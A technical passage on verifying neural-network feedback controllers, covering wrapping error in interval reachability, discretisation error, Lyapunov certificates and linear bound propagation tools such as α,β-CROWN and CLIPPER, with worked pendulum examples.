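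For a linear system $x_{t+1} = Ax_t$, each step multiplies the vector of box widths by exactly $|A|$, the matrix of absolute values, because a box discards the dependence between variables. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) shows this with a digital filter. The largest eigenvalue of the filter's matrix has magnitude 0.949, and the output settles near 14. But the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of absolute values is 2.208, so the interval around the output grows from a width of 0.1 to 117 after ten steps and about 320,000 after twenty.

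For the pendulum with the controller above, the largest eigenvalue of $|A|$ is 1.069, so the boxes grow by about 7 percent per step even though the set they enclose shrinks by 8 percent. The table shows the width of the angle's range when the angle and velocity ranges both start with width 0.2.

| Step | One-step boxes | Symbolic queries ending at 10, 20 and 25 | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.108 | 0.108 |
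| 20 | 0.79 | 0.057 | 0.045 |
| 25 | 1.10 | 0.046 | 0.029 |

The middle column uses the schedule that Sidrane and colleagues chose for their pendulum, which boxes the set three times instead of 25. Revol tests the same idea for linear iterations, computing a box only every $k$ steps, with $k$ chosen so that the largest eigenvalue of $|A^k|$ is below 1. Here $k = 3$ is enough, with an eigenvalue of 0.962, though a longer interval gives much tighter boxes.

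Another remedy keeps the one-step boxes but tilts them. In the coordinates $\theta + 0.14\,\omega$ and $\theta + 1.19\,\omega$, the closed loop multiplies one by 0.916 and the other by 0.284, so boxing adds no error after the first step. At step 25 the resulting angle range has its true width, 0.029. A MILP solver can minimise and maximise these sums as easily as the angle and the velocity. A network with different slopes in different regions has no single best tilt. Lohner's method, which Revol compares with several others, chooses new directions at every step, which requires a matrix factorisation each time. Affine arithmetic, the subject of Rump and Kashiwagi's paper, instead writes every variable as a sum of shared error terms, which preserves the link between angle and velocity from step to step.

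A symbolic query does not remove the error from the sine enclosure, because the solver can still pick the worst-case value of $v$ at every step. The $1.5\,\varepsilon$ therefore remains even if the verifier never replaces an intermediate set with a box.

### When a wider set makes a looser bound

So far $\varepsilon$ has been constant, but in practice the enclosure gap grows with the square of the current set's width, by the $Mw^2/(8n^2)$ law. A looser set therefore leads to a looser enclosure, which in turn loosens the next set.

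For one variable of width $w_t$, a simple model is

$$w_{t+1} = L\,w_t + \frac{c\,w_t^2}{n^2} .$$

The first term is the growth without any enclosure, and the second is the thickness of the enclosure times $k$, the coefficient of the curved term in the update. Over a segment of width $h$, the secant and the midpoint tangent bound a parabola from opposite sides. They are parallel and $Mh^2/8$ apart, so $c = kM/8$. The table uses $L = 1.1$, $c = 0.5$ and an initial width of 0.2.

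| Segments per side | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 21.7 | over a million | over a million | over a million |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.79 | 2.46 | 79 | over a million |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 1.02 | 1.97 | 4.64 |
| 8 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 1.46 | 2.52 |
| No gap | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 1.35 | 2.17 |

With two segments, the set is within 16 percent of the ideal width at step 5 but too wide to be useful at step 20. The width grows from 3.5 at step 16 to 9.3 at step 18 and 79 at step 20, so a short test run would have given little warning. With eight segments, the excess stays at 16 percent for the whole horizon.

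In a contracting loop, the same model has a threshold. If $L$ is below 1, the width shrinks as long as

$$w_t < \frac{n^2(1-L)}{c}$$

and grows without limit above that. At $L = 0.9$ and $c = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.2 with one segment and 0.8 with two. A set of width 0.3 would blow up in the first case and shrink to nothing in the second.

Enclosure error grows much more slowly for the pendulum than in the table. The pendulum's sine has a coefficient of 0.2 and a curvature of at most 1, which makes $c = 0.025$, so one segment per side gives slightly less error than four do in the table. The sine also stays between −1 and 1. Adding these two limits to the enclosure stops the feedback, since the sine can then widen the next velocity by at most 0.4. Squares and products have no such limits, so the squared speeds in the cruise control and the products in the unicycle are more exposed to this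 feedback.

Wrapping also widens the domains, because one-step boxes set them even when a symbolic query gives the final answer. In the linear pendulum example, the one-step box at step 25 is 38 times as wide as the true range, which raises the limit on the sine's gap by a factor of about 1,400. The symbolic boxes at steps 10 and 20 help because they are tight and because the one-step boxes that set the later domains restart from them.

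Sidrane and colleagues also tested their pendulum in NNV, a verification tool that computes the reachable set step by step and that they had adapted to discrete time. For the first 20 steps, NNV's sets were up to three or four orders of magnitude larger than OVERT's. In the last five steps, NNV's sets reached dimensions of around $10^6$, and some collapsed into lines that no longer contained the true states, probably because of numerical error. Sidrane and colleagues do not say which kind of error started the growth. The collapse is more worrying than the growth because a sound method can produce unsound sets once they grow this large.

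### What Euler's method leaves out

The errors described so far all make a proof harder but do not invalidate it. The error of Euler's method is different, because a proof about the discrete equations does not directly apply to the continuous pendulum.

By Taylor's theorem, each state variable satisfies

$$x_i(t+\Delta\tau) = x_i(t) + \Delta\tau\,\dot x_i(t) + \frac{\Delta\tau^2}{2}\,\ddot x_i(s)$$

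for some time $s$ during the step. Euler's method keeps the first two terms, so its error is at most $\tfrac12\Delta\tau^2$ times the largest value of $|\ddot x_i|$. This requires a torque that stays constant during the step. Digital controllers normally work that way, because they cannot evaluate the network at every instant and hold its output until the next sample.

With the benchmark's values, the pendulum's acceleration is $\ddot\theta = 2\sin\theta + 8u$, and the second derivative of its velocity is $\ddot\omega = 2\,\omega\cos\theta$ while $u$ is constant. At the first step, the controller $u = -\theta-\omega$ applies a torque between −1 and −1.4. The acceleration then reaches about −9.4, so the angle error is at most $0.005 \times 9.4 = 0.047$. The velocity error is much smaller because the velocity is still low. The table compares both errors with the sine's gap.

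| Error at the first step | Angle | Angular velocity |
|---|---|---|
| Sine enclosure, one segment per side | 0 | 0.0009 |
| Euler's method | 0.047 | 0.0036 |
| Euler's method with an added acceleration term | 0.0001 | 0.0036 |

Adding segments would do nothing about the largest number in this table. A verifier can account for it by adding a bounded disturbance to each equation:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + 0.1\,\omega_t + r_t, \qquad |r_t| \le 0.047 ,$$

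and likewise for the velocity. The solver treats $r_t$ as one more variable, with no 0–1 variables. If it finds no violation, none exists in the continuous pendulum at the sampling times either. The formal model in *Closing the Loop* already has room for such a term, since it includes a set of perturbations. Its update multiplies the perturbation by the time step, so the limits there would be 0.47 for the angle and 0.036 for the velocity.

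In the linear example, however, a constant angle disturbance adds up to 11.8 times its size over 25 steps. If the verifier allows an error of 0.047 radians at every step, the final angle can be off by 0.55 radians, more than twice the permitted overshoot. The actual acceleration falls as the rod settles, so a separate limit for each step would help, but removing the error at its source is simpler.

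The remainder in the angle equation comes mainly from the acceleration, which the query already contains. Adding it gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + 0.1\,\omega_t + 0.01\,v_t + 0.04\,u_t ,$$

where $v_t$ is the existing stand-in for the sine. The equation is still linear and needs no new enclosure. The remaining angle error depends on $\Delta\tau^3/6$ and is about 0.0001. The accumulated error from Euler's method, including the velocity's share, then stays below 0.01 radians in the linear example. The same correction for the velocity would bring in the product $\omega\cos\theta$, which does need an enclosure.

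Shorter plant steps are the more general solution. The controller still runs every 0.1 seconds, but the verifier applies the plant update twice with a step of 0.05. Each remainder falls by a factor of four, and their total by about half. The query gains a second sine per sample but no neurons. In one of their examples, Harapanahalli and colleagues call the controller every 0.25 seconds and integrate the plant in steps of 0.01. Boxing the set after every such step would add wrapping error, so the short steps belong inside a symbolic query.

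The limit on $|\ddot x_i|$ must hold for every state the system passes through during a step, including those between samples. This is easy to guarantee for the pendulum because $|\sin\theta| \le 1$ caps the acceleration at $2 + 8|u|$, which also caps the change in velocity. Other plants need a region that the system provably cannot leave within one step. Safety between samples also requires a margin, because by the secant formula the angle can dip below the straight line between two samples by up to $\tfrac18\Delta\tau^2\max|\ddot\theta|$, which is 0.012 for an acceleration of 9.4. Proving that the samples stay above −0.205 would also establish safety between them.

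Most published results do not include a term for discretisation error. Sidrane and colleagues verify discretised plants, warn that these are fundamentally different from the continuous ones, and decline to compare OVERT with continuous-time tools. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues also use Euler's method, following a verification competition's guidelines, and note that performance does not automatically carry over to continuous time. Their verdicts hold for the discrete models, and extending them to the physical system requires adding a disturbance to account for the discretisation error.

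### Keeping the growth down

Using more segments in late steps helps when the sets grow. In the model above, the thickness added at step $t$ is proportional to $w_t^2$, and the later steps multiply it by $L^{T-1-t}$. If $w_t$ grows like $L^t$, the step's contribution is proportional to $L^{T-1+t}$. At $L = 1.1$, the last of 25 steps contributes about ten times as much as the first, so the cube-root rule for dividing segments would give it about twice as many. In a contracting loop, the first sets are the widest, so extra segments at the end would be wasted.

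Sidrane and Tumova spend solving time on the early steps because small errors near the start compound over the rest of the horizon. They also point out that a short query can beat a long one if it starts from a tighter set.

Splitting the initial set into cells and analysing each separately shrinks every later set and enclosure, but the number of cells multiplies with each state variable. Splitting works better against the enclosure gap, which falls with the square of the cell width, than against wrapping, which falls only in proportion to the width because a smaller box still grows by the same factor per step. In the linear pendulum example, matching the three symbolic queries with one-step boxes would require splitting each variable's range into 62 parts, giving 3,844 cells. With four state variables, the same division would give nearly 15 million cells.

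Splitting the reachable set at later time steps puts the new cells where the set has become too wide. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) divides the state space anew at every time step, unlike earlier methods that divided only the initial set. Harapanahalli and colleagues' algorithm splits a box only when needed. It integrates the box over a fraction of the control interval, extrapolates its width to the end, and goes back to divide the box if the estimated width exceeds a limit. The new cells can reuse the larger box's network bounds, which avoids repeating the most time-consuming part of the computation.

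On a four-state vehicle over five control intervals, dividing only the initial set took 1.85 seconds and gave a final volume of 1.99, while splitting on demand took 1.58 seconds and gave 1.69. With more network bounds, dividing only the initial set took 4.27 seconds and gave 0.80, while splitting on demand took 3.33 seconds and gave 0.79. A looser width limit cut the time further, to 2.64 seconds, but raised the volume to 0.99. These gains are moderate, and the horizon is short. *Closing the Loop* found larger reductions in volume from splitting at later steps, though this took some extra time.

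Splitting the set at a later step cannot recover precision lost by boxing it earlier. Half the area of the box around the rotated square contains no reachable state, so splitting that box can produce empty cells, which the verifier must still propagate unless a symbolic query shows that they are empty. Splitting the initial set avoids this problem because its cells contain only possible starting states. Late splitting therefore works best just after a symbolic query has tightened the set.

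The remaining option is to change the controller. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) lists the accumulation of error over many steps as an open challenge and suggests modifying the training to make the analysis faster or tighter. A controller that makes the closed loop contractive reduces the carried error, so later sets stay narrow and the verifier has smaller enclosure domains. By the threshold formula, a modest number of segments can be enough for any horizon when $L$ is below 1.

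Training a network only for a small Lipschitz constant makes it easy to bound but can remove the feedback that stabilizes the pendulum. The flattest network applies a constant torque, and a deviation from vertical then grows by about 14 percent per step. Even if the closed loop contracts, the boxes may not shrink. The angle equation gives $|A|$ a diagonal entry of 1 whatever the controller does, so the largest eigenvalue of $|A|$ is at least 1. Training therefore cannot make ordinary one-step boxes of angle and velocity shrink indefinitely in the linear pendulum. The verifier has to use tilted boxes or longer symbolic queries to benefit from the contraction.

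## Can a one-step proof avoid the accumulation of error?

Enclosure error compounds because each step starts from the set computed for the step before. A verifier can avoid this by choosing a set $S$ in advance and proving that one step of the closed loop from any state in $S$ ends in $S$. Such a set is invariant, and if it contains every initial state and no unsafe state, the system stays safe forever. The enclosure error enters the proof once, and the query needs only one copy of the plant and the controller.

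### A set that the pendulum never leaves

Take the pendulum with the controller $u = -\theta - \omega$ again. Boxes tilted along $\theta + 0.14\,\omega$ and $\theta + 1.19\,\omega$ avoided the wrapping effect near vertical, and the same two sums define an invariant set:

$$-0.02 \le \theta + 0.14\,\omega \le 1.23, \qquad -0.2 \le \theta + 1.19\,\omega \le 1.44 .$$

The set contains every initial state, and its lowest angle is about −0.215, just above the safety limit of −0.2167. To prove invariance, the solver minimises and maximises each of the two sums after one step, which takes four small optimisation problems. The proof succeeds with a sine gap of up to 0.04, so the angle never falls below the limit, at step 25 or any later step. The set also fixes the enclosure's domain in advance, which avoids the circular dependency of unrolled queries.

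The error still has to fit within the slack that the closed loop leaves, which is only about 0.0013 at the lower limit on $\theta + 0.14\,\omega$. The sine gap fits because the update and the tilt together multiply it by 0.028. The angle error from Euler's method can reach 0.047 radians, many times the slack, so this set proves nothing about the continuous pendulum.

### Searching for a state where the function does not fall

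An invariant set shows that the state stays in a region, but not that the pendulum comes to rest upright. A Lyapunov function $V$ can show both. It is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and falls at every step. If $V$ falls throughout a region, a set $\{V \le \rho\}$ that lies well inside the region is invariant, and every trajectory that starts there converges to the equilibrium. The region of attraction is the set of all states from which the system converges to the equilibrium.

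Wu, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, train ReLU networks for both $V$ and the controller $\pi$, and check them with MILPs. They cut the region into boxes, or cells, and compute an affine lower and upper bound on the plant's update for each one. In each cell the solver looks for a state $x$ and a next state $x'$ with

$$V(x') - V(x) \ge -\zeta, \qquad f_{lb}(x) \le x' \le f_{ub}(x),$$

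where $\zeta$ is a small positive constant. The query contains two copies of $V$, one of the controller and the bounds on the plant. If no cell has a solution, $V$ falls by more than $\zeta$ from every state in the region. A second, smaller MILP looks for a state with $V(x) \le 0$.

The cells serve the same purpose as OVERT's segments, but each cell has its own MILP with one affine lower bound and one affine upper bound, so only the networks need 0–1 variables. Wu and colleagues start with few cells. When the solver returns a violation, they evaluate the true update at that state and split the cell if the violation disappears.

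In discrete time, a trajectory can jump over the edge of the region. Wu and colleagues therefore bound how far outside the region one step can carry a state, and minimise $V$ over the shell between the edge and that bound. They choose $\rho$ just below this minimum. A state in the region with $V \le \rho$ can't land in the shell, because $V$ would have to rise.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, object that this kind of method requires $V$ to decrease over the whole region, including at states outside the set it certifies. They require the decrease only where $V(x) < \rho$, and add the condition that the next state stays in the region. For the loop $x' = 0.9x$ in the plane with $V(x) = x^Tx$ and the region $[-1,1]^2$, this certifies the whole square, while the older approach certifies only the unit disc. On a flying robot with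 six state variables, the older condition was impossible to satisfy, because a search during training always found violations. A MILP can easily adopt the weaker condition by adding the linear constraint $V(x) \le \rho$, since it already represents $V(x)$.

### How the affine bounds are obtained

Wu and colleagues describe a general rule and a tighter one. The general rule needs only a Lipschitz constant $\lambda$ of the update. From the cell's lowest corner $x^l$, each component of the update satisfies

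$$f_j(x^l) - \lambda\sum_i (x_i - x_i^l) \;\le\; f_j(x) \;\le\; f_j(x^l) + \lambda\sum_i (x_i - x_i^l) .$$

These bounds are very loose. For the sine between 1 and 1.2, with $\lambda = 1$, the upper bound is 0.109 too high at the right end and the lower bound is 0.291 too low, while a secant and a tangent stay within 0.005 of the sine. Halving the cell width only halves the error of these bounds, whereas it divides the error of the secant and tangent by about four.

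The tighter rule applies where the function is convex in one variable and monotone in the others. The upper bound is a secant in the convex variable, with the others fixed at the values that make the function largest. The lower bound is a tangent, with the others fixed at the values that make it smallest. If more than one variable can serve as the convex one, any weighted average of the resulting bounds is also valid. For a product $xy$ on the unit square, this gives the bounds 0 and $(x+y)/2$, which differ from $xy$ by at most 1 and 0.5. The four McCormick planes reduce the largest gap to 0.25 on each side, so imposing several planes at once would have helped here.

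Wu and colleagues bound the sine in the pendulum and in a path-tracking car with α,β-CROWN, a network verifier based on linear bound propagation. They split the dynamics of the other plants into smaller functions, such as $x\cos y$, and bound each one separately.

### Why the proof fails near the equilibrium

Consider a plant with one state, $x' = x + 0.4\sin x + u$, and the controller $u = -0.5x$. The closed loop is

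$$x' = 0.5x + 0.4\sin x .$$

Since $|\sin x| \le |x|$, each step shrinks the state to at most 0.9 times its size. The function $V(x) = |x|$ therefore decreases by at least $0.1|x|$ per step, so the equilibrium at 0 is stable.

Now suppose the verifier replaces the sine with a variable $v$ that may differ from it by up to 0.01. For a small positive $x$, the next state can be as large as $0.9x + 0.004$, and the decrease that the solver can prove is only

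$$0.1x - 0.004 .$$

This is negative for $x < 0.04$. At $x = 0$, the solver can pick $v = 0.01$ and report that $V$ rises from 0 to 0.004. A gap of 0.0001 would shrink the region to $x < 0.0004$, but no fixed gap removes it, because the true decrease goes to zero at the equilibrium while the error does not.

The gap can shrink to zero at the equilibrium, however. If a cell boundary lies at 0, the tangent there gives $v \le x$ for positive $x$, which is exact at 0. The solver then gets $x' \le 0.9x$, and the proof holds all the way to the equilibrium. OVERT's bounds meet the sine at 0 for the same reason, but its margin for rounding would bring back a constant gap. Yang and colleagues also encourage their verifier to split the region at the equilibrium. They require $V$ to decrease by $\kappa V(x)$, where $\kappa$ is a small constant, so the required decrease shrinks along with $V$. Requiring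 a constant decrease $\zeta$ would fail near the equilibrium, because $V$ cannot fall by $\zeta$ once it is smaller than $\zeta$.

Even with exact bounds, rounding limits how close to the origin the solver can reliably verify the decrease. If the solver tolerates errors of $10^{-6}$, its check of the decrease of $0.1|x|$ becomes unreliable below $|x| = 0.00001$. With $V(x) = x^2$, the decrease is about $0.19x^2$, and this limit rises to about 0.002.

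Other researchers cover the neighbourhood of the equilibrium with a bound derived by hand, like the inequality $|\sin x| \le |x|$ used here. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves the decrease near the origin analytically and verifies the rest of the region separately. *Universal Approximation of Maximal Lyapunov Functions with Anchored Neural Networks* (2026) uses an analytic bound inside the neighbourhood and a nonlinear solver outside it. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) treats piecewise-linear plants, which have no gap, and accepts a certificate if the largest violation is exactly 0, attained at the equilibrium.

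### ε-stability

Wu and colleagues require their stability conditions to hold only outside a small box around the equilibrium. They call $V$ and $\pi$ ε-stable on a region if $V(0) = 0$ and, at every state in the region where some coordinate has absolute value at least $\varepsilon$, $V$ is positive and falls by more than $\zeta$ in one step. A trajectory in the invariant set must then reach the box in finite time. For example, if $V$ starts at 2 and $\zeta = 0.01$, the trajectory reaches the box within 200 steps, since $V$ would otherwise become negative outside it.

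The trajectory may leave the box again. All the experiments use $\varepsilon = 0.1$, which is 5.7 degrees for the pendulum's angle. With the controller that starts the pendulum's training, a state with angle and velocity both at 0.1 reaches a velocity of −0.21 in one step. The theorem shows that later states stay in a somewhat larger set $\{V \le c_2\varepsilon\}$, where $c_2$ depends on how steep the plant, the controller and $V$ are, and that the trajectory keeps returning to the small box. The larger set shrinks as $\varepsilon$ does, but each proof covers only one value of $\varepsilon$. The result is therefore practical stability, meaning that the system settles near the equilibrium without necessarily converging to it.

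The table gives averages over ten runs. The times include training, and the last column gives the results of replacing every MILP with dReal, which Wu and colleagues also tried. PVTOL is a simplified aircraft that takes off vertically.

| Plant | State variables | Each state variable within | Time | Size of certified set | With dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | ±12 | 8.1 s | 61 | 6.0 s |
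| Path tracking | 2 | ±3 | 14 s | 9 | failed within 600 s |
| Cartpole | 4 | ±1 | 0.9 hours | 0.021 | failed within 2 hours |
| PVTOL | 6 | ±1 | 13 hours | 0.011 | failed within 24 hours |

On the two smaller plants, the certified sets were more than four times as large as those of the best competing method, although most of the competitors were designed for continuous time. The cartpole's certified set has about 13 times the volume of the box that the proof leaves out (0.0016), but in four dimensions that makes it less than twice as wide on average.

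The PVTOL result is not valid. Yang and colleagues found that the published verification code had missed parts of the region, and that a corrected version failed on PVTOL. The largest system with a valid certificate from this method is therefore the cartpole.

### Functions that are positive by construction

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, keep the cells of Wu and colleagues but change the form of $V$. Their most successful design is the PLNet,

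$$V(x) = \tfrac12\,\|G(x) - G(0)\|^2 ,$$

where $G$ is a network whose construction guarantees that it stretches every distance by a factor between $\mu$ and $\nu$. This makes $V$ positive everywhere except at the equilibrium, so the solver has only the decrease left to check.

In each cell, α,β-CROWN bounds the update with affine functions of the state and control input. The solver then maximises $V(x') - V(x)$, and the cell passes if the upper bound on the maximum is negative. Because $V$ is quadratic in the outputs of $G$, the problem is a mixed-integer quadratic program, which generally takes longer to solve than a MILP. The encoding gives each neuron its own bounds, while Wu and colleagues use a single constant for the network. After certifying the initial region, the method checks successive rings around it, without retraining, until one fails.

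The table compares the PLNet with an ordinary ReLU network and a plain quadratic function $x^TPx$. The sizes are areas averaged over five runs, before and after adding rings.

| Plant | Form of $V$ | Initial area | Area with rings | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | PLNet | 132 | 821 | 259 s |
| Pendulum | Quadratic | 60 | 324 | 159 s |
| Pendulum | ReLU network | 40 | 194 | 243 s |
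| Path tracking | PLNet | 13.6 | 24.2 | 156 s |
| Path tracking | Quadratic | 12.1 | 55.8 | 73 s |
| Path tracking | ReLU network | 9.8 | 16.0 | 135 s |

The quadratic function beat the ReLU network in every comparison, and on path tracking its region extended much further than the PLNet's. A well-behaved shape seems to matter more here than flexibility. The PLNet tests support this, since the tightest limit on stretching, $\nu = 2\mu$, gave the largest area on both plants, although each setting was run only once. Both plants have just two state variables, and the pendulum is easy to control because its motor can produce about eight times the largest torque that gravity exerts, so the sine has little influence on whether the controller succeeds.

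Ledesma Martin and Pauli exclude a neighbourhood of the origin, as Wu and colleagues do, but their $V$ is positive there too, so only its decrease remains unproven. They state that the check gives practical stability at best and does not establish convergence to the equilibrium. However, their proposition about the certified region assumes that $V$ decreases at every state except 0, which the solver has not shown. The areas in the table are therefore regions of attraction only if trajectories that enter the excluded neighbourhood also converge to the equilibrium.

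### What the single step costs

Someone has to find the certificate before a solver can check it, and simple guesses often fail, even for a good controller. No box in angle and velocity is invariant for the pendulum if it allows positive velocities, because the next step from the corner with the highest angle and velocity takes the angle outside the box. The function $V = |\theta|$ also fails, because $|\theta|$ grows whenever the rod is moving away from vertical.

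Training can find better candidates, but it needs many rounds of counterexamples. Wu and colleagues find most of these with a fast gradient search and call the MILP solver only when that search finds none. With the solver alone, training on the pendulum took over 300 seconds instead of 8, and training on path tracking succeeded in only 10 percent of runs. Schwan and colleagues avoid searching for a new certificate by comparing the network with a baseline controller known to be stable and bounding the worst-case difference between the two.

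The number of cells multiplies with each state variable that appears in a nonlinear term. For the cartpole, Wu and colleagues divide the angle and its rate into intervals of 0.1, with finer ones near the origin, which gives about 400 cells. Dividing four variables that finely would give 160,000. For PVTOL, they divide four of the six variables much more coarsely, into 512 cells. Unrolled queries cover the states that the system can reach, but a certificate has to hold at every state in its region, including many that the system may never visit.

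We also learn little about the controller from a failed search. The solver may run out of time, the affine bounds may be too loose, or $V$ may be a poor choice for a stable loop. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) lists "inconclusive" as a normal outcome when the time budget ends. Even a violation confirmed against the true update rules out only that choice of $V$, whereas a confirmed counterexample from an unrolled query shows that the controller is unsafe.

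## Can bound propagation replace the MILP solver?

Unrolled queries and one-step certificates both leave the hardest work to a solver, usually a MILP solver. People who verify networks without a plant have largely moved to linear bound propagation, which replaces most of the solver's work with matrix multiplication. *Closing the Loop*, by Akinwande and colleagues, presents CLIPPER, which extends this approach to closed loops by simplifying enclosures until bound propagation can handle them.

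### Where the MILP solver loses time

A MILP solver works through a tree of cases and solves a linear program for each one. Undecided neurons make the tree larger, and neurons known to be switched on still add equations to each linear program. Ten steps of the unicycle's 500-neuron controller contain 5,000 neurons, even if only a few need a 0–1 variable.

The linear programs are also hard to speed up with a graphics processor (GPU). A GPU is fast when it performs the same arithmetic on many inputs at once, but the simplex method chooses each step from the result of the last. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes linear programming as the slow part of the older verifiers for this reason. Bound propagation usually gives a looser bound for each case, but it can compute bounds for thousands of cases at the same time.

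### Carrying straight lines backwards

A small closed loop with one state is enough to show the method. Let the state $x$ lie between 0 and 4, and let

$$x' = x^2 + u, \qquad u = -6\max(x-2,\,0).$$

The controller is a single neuron that pushes the state $x$ back once $x$ passes 2. The next state is $x^2$ when $x \le 2$ and $x^2 - 6x + 12$ when $x > 2$, so it always lies between 0 and 4. Suppose states above 5 are unsafe.

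Interval arithmetic bounds the square by 0 and 16 and the control input by −12 and 0, so it bounds the next state by −12 and 16. The upper limit combines the largest square, which requires $x=4$, with an inactive neuron, which requires $x \le 2$.

Linear bound propagation avoids most of this error by keeping $x$ in the formula until the end. Write $s$ for the square and $r$ for the neuron's output, so that $x' = s - 6r$. To bound $x'$ from above, the verifier replaces $s$ by an upper line, because its coefficient is positive, and $r$ by a lower line, because its coefficient is negative. The chord $4x$ lies above the square. Any line $\alpha(x-2)$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 lies below the neuron's output. Therefore

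$$x' \le 4x - 6\alpha(x-2).$$

The verifier uses the range of $x$ only at this step. The upper bound is 16 for $\alpha = 0$, 12 for $\alpha = 1$, and 8 for $\alpha = \tfrac23$, where the terms in $x$ cancel. The same method with the lines $s \ge 3x - 2.25$ and $r \le x/2$ gives the lower bound $x' \ge -2.25$.

In a deeper network, the verifier repeats this substitution layer by layer, from the output back to the input. It needs a range for each neuron's input before it can draw that neuron's lines, and the tightest simple way to get one is to run the same backward pass starting from that neuron. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. Since every $\alpha$ gives a valid bound, the verifier can improve the slopes by gradient steps and stop at any step.

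### Splitting cases without a linear program

If the bound is too loose, the verifier divides the problem into cases, as a MILP solver does. One option is to split a neuron into on and off. In the off case the example has $r = 0$ and $x \le 2$, but a plain backward pass ignores the condition on $x$ and returns $x' \le 4x \le 16$. Wang and colleagues include the condition through a multiplier. The quantity $2-x$ is never negative in this case, so adding $\beta(2-x)$ with any $\beta \ge 0$ keeps the upper bound valid:

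$$x' \le 4x + \beta(2-x).$$

With $\beta = 4$ the bound falls to 8. Wang and colleagues tune the multipliers and the slopes together by gradient steps. When the ranges of the neurons' inputs are fixed, the best bound equals the one from a linear program. The method can also tune those ranges, which the linear program cannot, so it often gets tighter bounds. On image-classification benchmarks, it was up to three orders of magnitude faster than branch and bound with linear programs. The resulting tool, α,β-CROWN, won the 2021 competition for network verifiers.

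Splitting the input box often makes more sense for controllers, because the state has only a few variables and a smaller box also fixes many neurons as active or inactive. Given the current bound $\underline a^\top x + \underline b$, α,β-CROWN usually halves the box along the variable with the largest $|\underline a_i|$ times width. It can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. Before any splitting, it runs a gradient search for a counterexample and then tries to verify the whole box in a single pass.

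### BART: one line on each side of an enclosure

Bound propagation needs one affine lower bound and one affine upper bound for each nonlinear term over a box. An enclosure has many pieces, which Akinwande and colleagues define on simplices instead of boxes when there are several variables. BART, the relaxation step of CLIPPER, converts the enclosure into a single pair of affine bounds over a box.

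Let the enclosure have grid points $p$ with lower values $L(p)$ and upper values $U(p)$, and choose any slope vector $a$. The plane $a\cdot x + b$ lies on or below the stored lower values exactly when $b \le L(p) - a\cdot p$ at every grid point. The largest such offset, and the matching one for an upper plane, are

$$b_L = \min_p\,\bigl(L(p) - a_L\cdot p\bigr), \qquad b_U = \max_p\,\bigl(U(p) - a_U\cdot p\bigr).$$

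Between the grid points, every $x$ is a weighted average of the corners $v_i$ of its simplex, with weights $\theta_i$ that are not negative and add up to 1. Both the plane and the enclosure's lower surface are linear on the simplex, hence

$$a_L\cdot x + b_L = \sum_i \theta_i\,(a_L\cdot v_i + b_L) \le \sum_i \theta_i\,L(v_i) \le f(x).$$

The bound is valid for any slope, because the offset moves the plane to the safe side of the whole grid. A bad slope only makes the bound loose.

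For $x^2$ on $[0,4]$ with four segments of width 1, the secants meet the curve at the integers. The tangents at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 cross 0.25 below the curve at 1, 2 and 3. The table shows how the offsets for slope 4 are calculated.

| Grid point $p$ | $U(p)$ | $L(p)$ | $U(p) - 4p$ | $L(p) - 4p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | −3 | −3.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.75 | −4 | −4.25 |
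| 3 | 9 | 8.75 | −3 | −3.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.75 | 0 | −0.25 |

The largest entry in the fourth column is 0 and the smallest in the fifth is −4.25, so BART returns $4x - 4.25 \le x^2 \le 4x$. These lines are up to 4.25 away from the curve, while the piecewise-linear enclosure stayed within 0.25 of it.

Changing the slope of the lower line moves it around the tangents, and slope 3 gives the line $3x - 2.25$ from the closed-loop example. On the upper side, no choice of slope recovers the secants, because any single line above the points at 0 and 4 also lies on or above $4x$ between them. BART therefore discards the part of the enclosure that would require 0–1 variables in a MILP.

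The best slope depends on the query. Slope 4 leaves the smallest area between the lower line and the parabola, but in the closed loop it gives $x' \ge -4.25$, while slope 3 gives the tighter bound $x' \ge -2.25$. CLIPPER therefore tunes the slopes for the bound it is computing, using 50 gradient steps.

Unlike the MILP encoding, BART does not need to list the simplices. For the six-variable grid with four points per axis, BART computes each bound with 4,096 subtractions, whereas the MILP must choose among 524,880 simplices.

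### RER: cutting along a grid line

To recover precision, CLIPPER splits the grid along an existing grid line and applies BART to each part. Akinwande and colleagues call this recursive enclosure refinement (RER) and prove that, with the same slopes, the two new relaxations stay within the old one.

Splitting the domain may not tighten the bounds if the slopes stay the same. If CLIPPER cuts the example at 2 and keeps slope 4, the offsets don't change, because the upper line touches the grid at both 0 and 4 and the lower line touches it at 2, which belongs to both halves. Changing the slopes to 2 and 6 gives the upper lines $2x$ and $6x - 8$, which reduces the largest gap above the curve from 4 to 1.

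Now the closed loop is easy to verify. For $x \le 2$ the neuron is off, and $x' \le 2x \le 4$. For $x \ge 2$ it is on, and

$$x' \le 6x - 8 - 6(x-2) = 4 .$$

| Method | Lower bound on $x'$ | Upper bound on $x'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | −12 | 16 |
| Bound propagation, no split | −2.25 | 8 |
| After splitting the neuron | −0.25 | 8 |
| After splitting the state at 2 | −0.25 | 4 |
| MILP with the four-segment enclosure | −0.25 | 4 |
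| True range | 0 | 4 |

Splitting the neuron leaves the upper bound at 8, because the enclosure still uses the line $4x$ over the whole domain. Splitting the state both fixes the neuron's phase and tightens the enclosure.

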